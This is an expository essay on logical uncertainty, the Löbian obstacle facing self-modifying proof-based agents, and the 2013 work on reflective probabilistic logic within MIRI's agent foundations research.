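# Logical uncertainty and logical induction: from proof to probability in agent foundations

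## Two kinds of uncertainty and the limits of proof

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things already known, such as the output of a known program. A person can know every relevant fact and still be uncertain because they haven't had time to work out the answer. Logical induction, a theory from 2016, describes how a reasoner in that position could assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them as it keeps thinking. It came from researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of highly capable AI. Between 2013 and 2016, these researchers moved from models of agents that act only on proofs to models of agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

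*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes logical uncertainty from ordinary uncertainty with the example of a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. An onlooker may know exactly what algorithm the computer runs and still be unable to predict its output. The uncertainty is ordinary if the onlooker does not know the input, perhaps because it was decided by a coin toss they did not see. It is logical if they know the input but have not worked out what the program does with it. The program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, for example.

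Doubt about the coin is empirical uncertainty, which concerns the state of the world and can't be reduced without observation. Doubt about the digit is logical uncertainty, which thinking alone can reduce. A chess player can see the whole position and may still not know who is winning, and that uncertainty is purely logical. Most practical cases involve both kinds. A poker player, for example, faces logical uncertainty and also can't see the other players' cards.

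Mathematicians often put rough numbers on logical uncertainty. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of a very large number N. Before trying any division, a reasonable probability that N is prime is about 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number of a hundred digits. Seeing that the last digit is odd should double the probability to about 1 in 115, and finding that the number is not divisible by 3 should raise it to about 1 in 77. The probability changes through arithmetic alone, even though the number was prime or composite from the start.

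Garrabrant and colleagues open their paper with a grander example, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. In 2016 it was the standard example of a statement with a good deal of evidence but no proof. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, has since found a proof working with the company's model Claude. He released it on 20 November 2026, as Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified both the statement and the proof as correct. The hypothesis had always followed from the axioms, so the proof removed a logical uncertainty. But most mathematicians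 became certain through empirical evidence, since few can have read 17 million lines in a day. They learned that several independent checking programs had accepted the file.

### Why a coherent reasoner cannot doubt a digit of pi

Probability theory is the natural tool for this, but its standard form does not work. Yuan lists the rules that probabilities for statements must obey to be coherent. A trivially true statement gets probability 1, equivalent statements get the same probability, and for any statements A and B, the probability of B is the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "B and not A". The usual argument for these rules is that a bookmaker could offer anyone who breaks them a set of bets that would lose that person money whatever happens.

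If A implies B, the rules of probability require B to be at least as probable as A. In that case, "A" and "A and B" are equivalent, so they have the same probability. The probability of B is the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "B and not A", which cannot be negative.

Now let B be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If B is true, a finite calculation proves it, so B follows from the rules of arithmetic alone. Anything that follows from arithmetic alone also follows from arithmetic plus any other statement, so "1+1=2" implies B. A coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1+1=2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to the denial of B, and the reasoner must give B probability 0. Either way, a coherent reasoner who has not done the calculation cannot give the sensible answer of about one in ten. Garrabrant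 and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

The trouble arises because standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner already knows every consequence of what it believes. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates this with a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, which takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. The theory allows a reasoner to be unsure which machine is in the box, but it assumes that a reasoner who knows the machine also knows immediately where the ball will come out, however complicated the machine is.

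The gap matters outside mathematics too. To update a hypothesis on evidence by Bayes' theorem, a reasoner must know how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, which requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. The reasoner can't just assign the missing probabilities by hand and leave the rest of the theory unchanged. *Logical Uncertainty*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where several of these researchers posted early work, gives the example of a bet on whether the googolth digit of pi (the digit in place 10^100) is odd. Suppose the reasoner gives odd and even a probability of 0.5 each. One of these answers is false, and a false statement of arithmetic implies anything, including that the reasoner wins a billion dollars. Since a statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it, winning the billion must have a probability of at least 0.5, so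 the reasoner should be willing to pay half a billion dollars for the bet.

An obvious fix is to suspend the rule for any implication that nobody has yet proved. Garrabrant and colleagues mention versions by the philosopher Ian Hacking, in 1967, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in 2014. They object that this leaves open what to believe in the meantime. A reasoner who was 99% sure, for no reason, that the googolth digit is a 9 would break none of the relaxed rules. As of January 2015 there was still no satisfactory theory, according to the abstract of Soares and Fallenstein's paper on the subject, which appears in MIRI's *New report*.

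### What proof can and cannot settle

If probability has this defect, one might rely on proof instead. MIRI's researchers began with proof and ran into limits established by theorems of mathematical logic from the 1930s and 1950s.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes a formal theory as a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A theory proves a statement if such a list exists for it. A machine can always check whether a given list is a proof, as the checkers did with Alpöge's file. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent theory is useless because every statement follows from a contradiction.

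Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms cover zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and the principle of induction: if zero has some property, and whenever a number has it the next one does too, then every number has it. One can code programs and proofs as numbers, so PA contains statements about them. Soares and Fallenstein point out that, for the box with two chutes, some sentence of arithmetic is true exactly when the ball comes out at the top. Uncertainty about what a fully described machine will do therefore becomes uncertainty about a sentence. For each statement, PA also contains a sentence that is true exactly when PA proves that statement, and the difficulties start with these sentences.

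Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic has some statement in its language that it can neither prove nor refute. His second theorem is that such a theory cannot prove its own consistency. For example, if PA is consistent, PA cannot prove that it is. A stronger consistent theory may prove the consistency of PA, but not its own.

Alfred Tarski showed that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic has no formula that means "is a true sentence of arithmetic". For such a formula, the theory would have to prove, for every sentence A, that the formula applies to A if and only if A. One could then construct a version of the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", and derive a contradiction. Truth is therefore not definable inside PA, although provability in PA is.

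This makes it awkward to express confidence in one's own proofs. No single sentence of PA expresses "everything PA proves is true", so each statement A needs its own sentence, "if PA proves A, then A". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA proves such a sentence only when it already proves A. For example, a consistent PA does not prove "0=1", so it does not prove "if PA proves 0=1, then 0=1" either. Because PA refutes "0=1", that sentence is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent, which makes Gödel's second theorem a special case of Löb's. Mathematicians who work in PA generally take all of these sentences for granted, but an agent that may act only on what PA proves cannot rely on them all. This is a serious handicap when it has to judge another agent that reasons as it does.

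A reasoner can lack a proof for two different reasons. A proof that settles the digit of pi exists, but the reasoner has not done the computation needed to find it. A proof in PA that PA is consistent does not exist, so a faster computer would help only with the digit. As Yuan explains, a reasoner with coherent probabilities who accepts the axioms of PA can still be unsure whether PA is consistent, since the axioms leave that open, but can have no doubts about pi. No program can decide, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether PA proves it, so no computer can be logically omniscient, however fast it is.

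Without a proof, a reasoner needs some other standard for its beliefs. One of the oldest is calibration, which means that statements given probability p turn out true about a fraction p of the time. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that someone is not particularly reliable if the statements they give 30% turn out true 80% of the time. Calibration is a property of many judgments taken together, so learning the googolth digit of pi can't show that 10% was the right probability for its being a 7. Calibration is also compatible with knowing very little. A reasoner who gives 10% to "this digit is a 7" at every place in pi is well calibrated if a tenth of the digits are 7s. A reasoner who has computed every digit and gives only 0 or 1 is also well calibrated.

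### Agent foundations and guaranteed safe AI

MIRI became interested in these questions because of its view of AI. Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of how an agent that is part of the world it reasons about should ideally reason and choose. Soares and Fallenstein, who wrote MIRI's agenda for the field, expected AI systems to exceed human abilities eventually. They thought that no amount of testing alone would justify trusting such a system in situations its designers had never imagined, and that one would also need to understand precisely what problem it was solving. Their example was computer chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal player in terms of a full tree of moves. No machine could search the whole tree, but the description made clear what a practical program was approximating. Logical uncertainty was one of four topics in the part of the agenda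 on reliable agents, along with world-models, decision theory and reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. The agenda left out program verification, which means proving that software meets its specification. Soares and Fallenstein called it crucial for extremely reliable programs, but omitted it mainly because many others were already working on it.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines guaranteed safe AI as a family of approaches in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, relative to a mathematical model of the world. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound.

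Both lines of work accept a probability where one might have hoped for a proof, but their probabilities may concern different things. The one-in-ten chance of a 7 is about the result of a calculation that nobody has done. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a machine injures someone could be about that as well, if the doubt is over what its program will do in circumstances that its engineers have described completely. It could equally be about which circumstances will arise, as with the unseen coin, or about whether the engineers' description is right. Whether MIRI's researchers anticipated guaranteed safe AI or answered a different problem depends on which of these uncertainties the probabilities in each line of work describe.

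## Why an agent that acts only on proofs cannot trust its successor

Löb's theorem became a practical concern for MIRI when its researchers tried to describe an AI system that improves its own program. Such a system has to judge its successor, which may be a modified version of itself or a new agent that it builds. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies "tiling agents", which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals. Those agents can approve others in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. If the pattern broke, people could no longer rely on later agents just because they had been careful with the first.

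An agent can't judge a smarter successor by working out in advance everything it will do, because a successor it could predict that fully would not be smarter. Soares and Fallenstein take this observation from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who named it the Vingean principle after the novelist Vernor Vinge. In their example, engineers could use existing verification methods to make sure that a drone obeys its rules of engagement. An AI general running a whole war, however, would come up with strategies that nobody had listed, so any argument for trusting it would have to be based on how it makes decisions.

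### The Löbian obstacle, step by step

Suppose an agent controls a dam and acts only when it has proved that the action is safe, meaning that the town below will not flood. Its proofs are in a theory T, which consists of the usual axioms of mathematics and a description of the dam. The agent is considering handing control to a faster program that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. The handover is itself an action, so the agent must first prove that it is safe. The successor might, for example, open the main gate at noon. Let S be the statement that doing so is safe.

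1. The agent reads the successor's program and proves in T that the successor will open the gate only if it has found a proof of S in T.
2. It follows, still in T, that if the successor opens the gate, then T proves S.
3. The agent needs a different conclusion, which is that if the successor opens the gate, then S is true.
4. To get there, it needs the sentence "if T proves S, then S".

The agent's designers would accept that if T proves S, then S is true, because they chose T believing what it proves. But the agent has to prove this implication in T, and by Löb's theorem it can do so only if T already proves S.

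This follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S", and add to T the assumption that S is false. The enlarged theory then proves that T does not prove S. But if the enlarged theory were inconsistent, T would prove S, so the enlarged theory has in effect proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent theory can do that, so the enlarged theory is inconsistent, and T proves S.

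To approve the successor in general, the agent needs a sentence of this kind for everything the successor might do, including opening every gate during a flood. If T proved all these sentences, it would also prove that every one of those actions is safe. But T's description of the dam implies that some are unsafe, so T would be inconsistent. If T is consistent, then, the agent must reject a successor that follows exactly the same rule as the agent, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. The agent could still approve a successor by checking every possible action separately, but then it would gain little by handing over.

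Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derived the obstacle for an agent that compares expected utilities. The expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Their agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent does not trust this component, so each suggestion must come with a proof in T that

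EU(suggested action) ≥ EU(default action).

If the proof does not check, the agent takes the default. Anyone who believes T's theorems can see that such an agent never does worse in expectation than the default.

Now suppose the suggestion is to build a successor of the same design. The agent may well be able to prove that the switch would do no harm if the successor always took its own default action, because that depends only on facts about the environment. But it must also prove that the successor's actual choices will be at least as good as the successor's default, which requires knowing that whatever T proves is true. If T proved the required sentences, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the default the worst policy.

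An agent cannot get round this by using a theory whose axioms state that whatever the theory proves, even with these same axioms, is true, because such a theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem with an agent that uses such a theory and wants a button pressed but does not care when. The agent can press the button now or wait and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, it will next time either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so it is fine to wait. The agent repeats this reasoning at every step and never presses the button, which Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses only ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot prove that waiting is fine, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle prevents a mistake in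 this case, and a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

The same trouble affects an older design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. It cannot prove the consistency of a new machine that uses the same theory. Fallenstein and Soares found a second, odder problem. The machine has to prove that rewriting is better than staying as it is, but it can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. A machine with an inconsistent theory can prove anything, so it might happen to approve the best possible policy. The machine therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

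### Escapes that stay within proof

An agent can avoid the obstacle if its successor uses a weaker theory. Let T0 be ZFC. Let T1 be T0 plus, for each statement, the axiom that the statement is true if T0 proves it. T2 adds the same axioms about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, because T7 contains the axioms about T6 that no consistent theory can contain about itself. The dam controller could then hand over to its faster program. But as Fallenstein and Soares point out, after seven rewrites the agent is down to ZFC and can't justify an eighth this way.

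In 2016, the funder Open Philanthropy asked a dozen anonymous reviewers to assess MIRI's work while it was considering a grant. One of them, in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), suggested using a finite chain, made as long as one likes, as an easier solution than those MIRI usually pursued. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, answered that MIRI was studying the obstacle because the best available models of abstract reasoning broke down when applied to their own reasoning, not because it had arithmetical agents it wanted to run and only needed to pick a big number for them. A long chain would avoid this problem in practice but would not explain it.

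Fallenstein also found an infinite sequence of theories, all of which prove only true statements, in which each theory can prove that the next is trustworthy. An agent could use this sequence to justify any number of rewrites. However, the trust covers only statements that something holds at every time, where a computer could check each time separately. "Up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world", asserted for every t, has this form if the environment is computable, but "The button will be pressed eventually" does not. Fallenstein and Soares showed that some comparisons of total utility can also be put into this form if utility counts for less and less the further in the future it is.

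Parametric polymorphism, another idea of Fallenstein's, lets every generation use the same theory. It adds to the theory a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. It also adds a weakened form of self-trust: if the theory proves a statement about κ, and κ is greater than zero, then the statement is true with κ−1 in place of κ. Suppose the dam controller and its successor each act only if they can prove that the town will stay dry for the next κ steps. The controller can then conclude that the town will stay dry for κ−1 steps after the handover. The controller itself checks the one step that the handover takes, which makes κ steps in all, so its rule allows the handover. The successor can use the same argument about its own successor.

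The theorems of this theory are true whichever number κ stands for. An observer can therefore conclude that the town will stay dry as long as the agents keep following the rule, but the agent cannot, because its theory does not determine how large κ is. The designers also have to express the goal in steps that agents can count, which is easier for keeping a town dry than for getting a button pressed at some unspecified time.

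In 2015, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar brought this line of work into software using HOL, a logic for computer-checked proofs. One of their examples was an operating system that may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a particular file. One of Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers believed their system was the first general-purpose proof system to support self-trust to any chosen depth. Each extra layer requires assuming that another enormous infinite set exists. The reviewer also noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a real program that updates itself.

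By then the known schemes could handle both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems written after a MIRI summer workshop, still calls these schemes "by no means satisfactory". It says they passed the only tests available, which made their remaining flaws hard to identify.

### What MIRI wanted proofs for

This work on proof gave MIRI a reputation for wanting to prove with certainty that a real AI system was safe. Critics often accused Yudkowsky of advocating "provably friendly" AI ("friendly" was MIRI's word for safe and beneficial). Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, rejected the idea in the blog post *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013).

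Muehlhauser used examples from cryptography to argue that nobody can be completely certain that a formal specification covers everything that matters, or that a complex proof has no mistakes. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently break his encryption system could also efficiently factor large numbers. People called the system provably secure, although nobody had proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a chosen message, which the formal definition of security had not covered. A digital signature scheme from 2007 came with a four-page security proof that contained an error, and other researchers broke the scheme two years later. Muehlhauser expected specification to be even harder for friendliness than for security, because it involves philosophy. He thought a friendly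 AI might work with a proof but would certainly fail without one.

At first he could find no case of Yudkowsky using the phrase "provably friendly". A year later he added several similar phrases that a reader had sent in, including "provably correct Friendly AI" from October 2008. In December 2008, Yudkowsky also wrote of a mind that could modify itself with "deterministic precision". So the critics' impression had some basis. In a 2005 message, Yudkowsky had explained what he valued in proof. He wrote that a proof is not certain, because the axioms might be inconsistent, but that if they are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten.

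Small risks accumulate in a system that changes itself many times. Suppose each change has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting the system's goals. After 1,000 changes, the chance that the goals are intact is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. After 10,000 changes, it is less than 1 in 20,000. If one proof covers all the changes, the remaining doubt is about the axioms and the specification, and it does not grow with each change.

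Yudkowsky made the point in October 2013 to Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who were sceptical of MIRI's strategy (transcript in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2014). Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky would not accept any statistical guarantee. Yudkowsky said he would happily take a 99.999% chance that a system would work, but did not believe that statistical testing could establish even 90%. A system would meet very different conditions once it became superintelligent, so earlier trials would not be representative. He also thought logic a poor fit for the outside world, which a system would have to reason about using probabilities. The theorems would instead be about the system's reasoning. He doubted that one could prove that a system approximates Bayesian updating and loses no further accuracy when it modifies itself. But he thought one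 might be able to prove that the system can expect its reasoning to improve, without a fresh, independent chance of error at each self-modification.

MIRI's technical papers make similarly limited claims. Fallenstein and Soares call it unrealistic to assume that an agent reasons about its environment through formal logic. They used logic because it is a natural tool for reasoning about source code and they expected similar problems in other frameworks. In their research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI system might need to check dangerous self-modifications with something like the formal verification engineers use for autopilot software, even if it did most of its reasoning under logical uncertainty. MIRI said in January 2015 that real agents were unlikely to act entirely on proofs, and that proofs were just the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

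So MIRI did not seek certainty about how a real system would behave in the world. Yudkowsky came closer to seeking certainty about self-modification, where he wanted a core that "always works", at least if the axioms are sound. He wanted theorems about whether a system would go on reasoning well after it had changed itself, whereas the guarantees in guaranteed safe AI concern a system's effects on a modeled world.

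### Whether practical agents would meet the obstacle

One of Open Philanthropy's staff reviewers argued on MIRI's behalf that the Löbian obstacle matters to real agents even if they never act only on proofs, because good practical reasoning would resemble logic closely enough for obstacles to proof to obstruct it too. Soares said that this did not quite capture MIRI's thinking, since the systems it had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than people do. MIRI used logic because it was the main tool mathematics had for expressing claims such as "this program outputs 7", and was working on probabilistic tools to replace it.

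Paul Christiano, who had helped refine the tiling work at a workshop in November 2012, doubted that the problem needed special attention. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on the Arbital wiki, he considers an agent that shares our values and estimates things as well as we do. When it considers building a successor, it has to estimate how good the world would be with that successor in it. This is one more quantity to estimate, and the agent will not get it predictably wrong. It doesn't need an axiom that its own reasoning is sound. People don't have one either, and they trust themselves, to the extent that they do, because of their track record.

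Christiano also disputed the picture of endless self-modification. Ten improvements of 30% multiply a system's efficiency by more than 13, by which time the original design work is obsolete, so he thought it made more sense to talk about tens of changes than billions. If each of ten independent changes had a 1 in 1,000 risk, the total risk would be only about 1%. He also expected earlier versions to watch over later ones, and thought an agent that could reason as well as a person could assess these risks for itself.

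Several of Open Philanthropy's reviewers agreed with Christiano or made related points, and Soares conceded much of what they said. He thought principled probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the difficulty, since people more or less manage to trust themselves. But he did not accept that practical agents were safe from it merely because they would rely on heuristics. If a heuristic approximates a method that would not work, it probably won't work well either. The self-referential constructions behind Gödel's and Tarski's theorems can also arise in systems that aren't built on logic.

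The button example gives Soares some support, because its informal version needs no axioms, only an agent that trusts its later self enough. It is weaker evidence about the kind of agent Christiano described, which judges itself by its record. After waiting a thousand times, such an agent might notice that waiting has never got the button pressed. Soares himself thought the main disagreement was about two other questions, which the Löbian obstacle does not settle. He suspected that MIRI thought it much harder than Open Philanthropy's advisers did to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also had more hope than the advisers that basic research could influence which kind of system came first.

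Later work partly supports both sides. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong observed that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically (recounted in Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025). But he did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, and in 2025 Demski and colleagues were still sketching basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility. MIRI's first attempt at a probabilistic alternative was already under way in 2013. According to Muehlhauser, in Open Philanthropy's transcript, it came out of the same November 2012 workshop where Christiano and others worked on tiling agents.

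## Probabilistic reflection and the 2013 way round Tarski's theorem

Paul Christiano came to the November 2012 workshop with an idea for using probabilities to get round the Löbian obstacle. Tarski had shown that the language of a theory like PA cannot contain a formula that picks out that language's true sentences. Christiano suggested that such a language might still be able to describe the probabilities of its own sentences. He developed the idea with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász in *Definability of "Truth" in Probabilistic Logic*, which appeared in draft in March 2013. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalls that the group spent a week proving that one version after another could not work, and then, the day after the workshop should have ended, found one that seemed to.

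Logicians already had two standard responses to Tarski's theorem, according to the paper excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). The more popular one is to discuss the truth of a language's sentences only in a richer language. The other is to accept that some sentences, such as the liar, are neither true nor false. Christiano and his co-authors found this second response unsatisfying because there is no way to test within the language whether a sentence is undefined, and because many useful self-referential statements become undefined along with the paradoxes. They proposed giving such sentences probabilities between 0 and 1. They thought this would lose very little, since people already have to treat most meaningful claims that way.

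### A probability assignment that describes itself

The construction starts from a theory T, such as PA. A model of T is a mathematical structure in which T's axioms hold and every sentence of the language is either true or false. T neither proves nor refutes some sentences, and each of these is true in some models and false in others. An assignment P of probabilities to sentences is coherent if one can spread a total weight of 1 over the models so that the probability P(φ) of each sentence φ is the weight of the models in which φ is true. T's theorems are true in every model, so they all have probability 1.

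This definition fits the rules for coherent probabilities that Yuan listed. Given an assignment P that obeys the rules, one can go through all the sentences in order and, for each one that is still undecided, randomly accept either it or its negation, using the probabilities P gives conditional on everything accepted so far. The result is a complete description of one possible mathematical world, and φ is true in it with probability exactly P(φ).

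The next step is to add a symbol, Pr, that is meant to stand for P. The language can then express claims such as "Pr(φ) is between 0.2 and 0.3", and P gives probabilities to these claims too. Coherence alone does not make them accurate. A reasoner could give φ probability 1 while being certain that it gives φ probability 0. To prevent this, the paper requires a reflection principle. For every sentence φ of the enlarged language and all rational numbers a and b,

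if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1.

Here P is the actual assignment, described from outside, and Pr is the reasoner's own name for it. If P(φ) is 0.25, for example, the reasoner is certain that its probability for φ is between 0.24 and 0.26, and also between 0.2499 and 0.2501. Because a may be below 0 and b above 1, the principle also covers sentences with probability exactly 0 or 1.

Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences gives a sentence G that amounts to "my probability is below 0.5", so G is true exactly when Pr(G) < 0.5.

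- Suppose P(G) is 0.6. By the reflection principle, the reasoner is certain that Pr(G) is above 0.5. It is therefore certain that G is false, so P(G) must be 0, which is a contradiction. The same happens with any other value above 0.5.
- Suppose P(G) is 0.4. The reasoner is certain that Pr(G) is below 0.5, and therefore that G is true, so P(G) must be 1. Any other value below 0.5 leads to the same contradiction.
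- Suppose P(G) is 0.5. The reasoner is certain that Pr(G) is between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and so on. None of these intervals settles whether Pr(G) is slightly below 0.5. The reasoner can give that a probability of 0.5, which is then also the probability of G.

The strict inequalities allow P(G) to be 0.5. If the principle also applied when P(φ) equals a or b, one could set both a and b to 0.5. The reasoner would then be certain that Pr(G) is exactly 0.5 and that G is false, so no value for P(G) would work.

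Sentences like G can also describe ordinary situations. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, adapts an example in which Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. Alice can't pretend, so she will get the promotion if and only if her degree of belief that she will get it is below one half. If she has coherent beliefs and knows them exactly, she can't settle on any degree of belief.

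Abram Demski, commenting on Yudkowsky's announcement, objected that one-way principles like this were already familiar. Many theories of truth keep only one direction of Tarski's requirement that A holds if and only if "A" is true. A theory that keeps only the step from A to "'A' is true" may count too many sentences as true, including some sentences and their negations. Demski asked what stopped P from satisfying the principle trivially, by giving probability 1 to every statement of the form "a < Pr(φ) < b".

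The answer was that coherence rules this out, because Pr(φ) has a single value and cannot be both below 0.3 and above 0.4. Coherence also gives a form of the reflection principle's converse. If P assigns any positive probability to "a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b", then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. Otherwise P(φ) would lie in some interval outside that range, and the reflection principle would make the reasoner certain that Pr(φ) lay there too. Demski accepted this and observed that the system asserts slightly too many strict inequalities. Another participant added that it also asserts slightly too few non-strict ones, and that this combination is how it avoids contradiction. So the objection is right that the principle runs one way, but the principle and this form of its converse together fall short of Tarski's requirement only at the endpoints of intervals.

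Another commenter caught a mistake in the first draft. A missing prime mark limited the theorem to sentences without the new symbol, so an assignment that used only the probabilities 0 and 1 would have satisfied it. The proof already established the stronger statement about the whole enlarged language. That statement is not trivial, because G must have probability 0.5.

### Why such an assignment exists

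The case of G alone shows the idea of the existence proof. Suppose a reasoner is certain, to any finite precision, that Pr(G) is some guessed value p. If p is below 0.5, the reasoner must give G probability 1, and if p is above 0.5, it must give G probability 0. If p is exactly 0.5, it can give G any probability from 0 to 1. A graph of the probability it gives against p stays at 1, drops vertically at 0.5, and continues at 0. The graph crosses the diagonal, where the probability given equals the guess, at 0.5. With exact self-knowledge, the reasoner would have to give G probability 0 when p is 0.5, so the graph would jump over the diagonal.

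The full proof does the same for all sentences together. A guess is now a coherent assignment P, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each sentence. The possible answers to P are the coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every sentence of the form a < Pr(φ) < b, with a and b rational, that is true when Pr stands for P. An assignment that is a possible answer to itself satisfies the reflection principle.

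An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that such an assignment exists if certain conditions hold. The space of coherent assignments must be convex, which it is, because a weighted average of two coherent assignments is also coherent. The space must also be compact, a condition that resembles being closed and bounded in ordinary space. Every guess must have at least one possible answer, and it does, because T does not mention Pr, so one can always take a model of T and interpret Pr there as the guess. The set of answers to each guess must also be convex.

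The remaining condition is that if a sequence of guesses converges, and a sequence of possible answers to them also converges, then the limit of the answers is a possible answer to the limit of the guesses. This again depends on the strict inequalities. If a probability is strictly between a and b, then so is any probability close enough to it, whereas a probability equal to a could have neighbours outside the interval.

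The theorem shows that at least one reflective assignment exists, but not how to find one or which one to choose. In an example from Campbell-Moore, a yoga teacher reliably tells you that you can do a handstand if and only if your degree of belief that you can is at least one half. Being certain that you can and being certain that you can't both satisfy the reflection principle. About a year later, *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* revisited the paper and tried to analyze such self-supporting sentences with a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem.

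### The limits of its self-knowledge

A reflective reasoner knows its own probabilities to any finite precision but not exactly. One of the paper's authors considered this a minor drawback, and pointed out in the discussion that he never relies on exact comparisons between decimal numbers when he writes code either. But the small errors have strange consequences.

Let H be the sentence "the probability of this sentence is below 1". If P(H) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of that and therefore certain of H, so P(H) must be 1. The reasoner is then certain that Pr(H) is below 1. By the reflection principle, it is also certain that Pr(H) is above 0.99, 0.9999, and so on, but no real number is below 1 and above all of these.

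P must therefore put its probability on models that contain infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* gives a general theorem, which it credits to Benja Fallenstein. If T extends PA, every coherent reflective assignment gives probability zero to the standard models, in which the only natural numbers are the familiar 0, 1, 2 and so on. The proof assumes that probabilities add up correctly over infinitely many separate cases. If they only have to add up over finitely many, one can construct an assignment that uses only standard models and satisfies a version of the principle.

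The reasoner also cannot believe the reflection principle as a general statement about itself. If it did, and also believed that its probabilities were coherent, it could reason that Pr(H) cannot be below 1, because it would then be certain that Pr(H) is below 1 and hence certain of H. It would conclude that Pr(H) is 1 and therefore that H is false, but it has to give H probability 1.

*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that a reflective reasoner can't assign any positive probability to its own coherence and the general reflection principle both holding. This ruled out a plan by Christiano, Fallenstein and others, in which a reasoner would start with some small probability that its own reflection principle was true and gain more self-trust by repeatedly conditioning on it. A weaker internal principle, perhaps with a margin of error,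 might still be possible. Christiano had an argument against a fixed small margin, but there was no careful write-up.

The philosophers Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb found the same pattern in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022), which studies an axiom system for probabilities of sentences that may themselves mention probability. The system has the usual rules of probability, plus a rule that whatever it proves has probability 1. It becomes inconsistent if one adds the axiom that when a sentence has probability 1, the claim that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. The proof uses a liar sentence much like H. Cieśliński and colleagues note, however, that this principle could still be true in some model of the system. Adding it as an axiom causes inconsistency because the system then has to give the axiom itself probability 1. Similarly, the 2013 principle is true of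 the reasoner, but the reasoner can't believe it in general.

They also show that no consistent extension of their system can prove that everything it proves has probability 1. This weakens the hope that probability would make Löb's theorem harmless, because the system cannot prove this about all its own theorems even though having probability 1 is a weaker claim than being true.

### Other theories of self-referential probability

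Campbell-Moore describes the underlying problem as a clash between the laws of probability and introspection, which here means being certain of one's own probabilities. In her reading, Christiano and his co-authors kept the laws of probability and weakened introspection to cover only open intervals. She develops theories that make different compromises.

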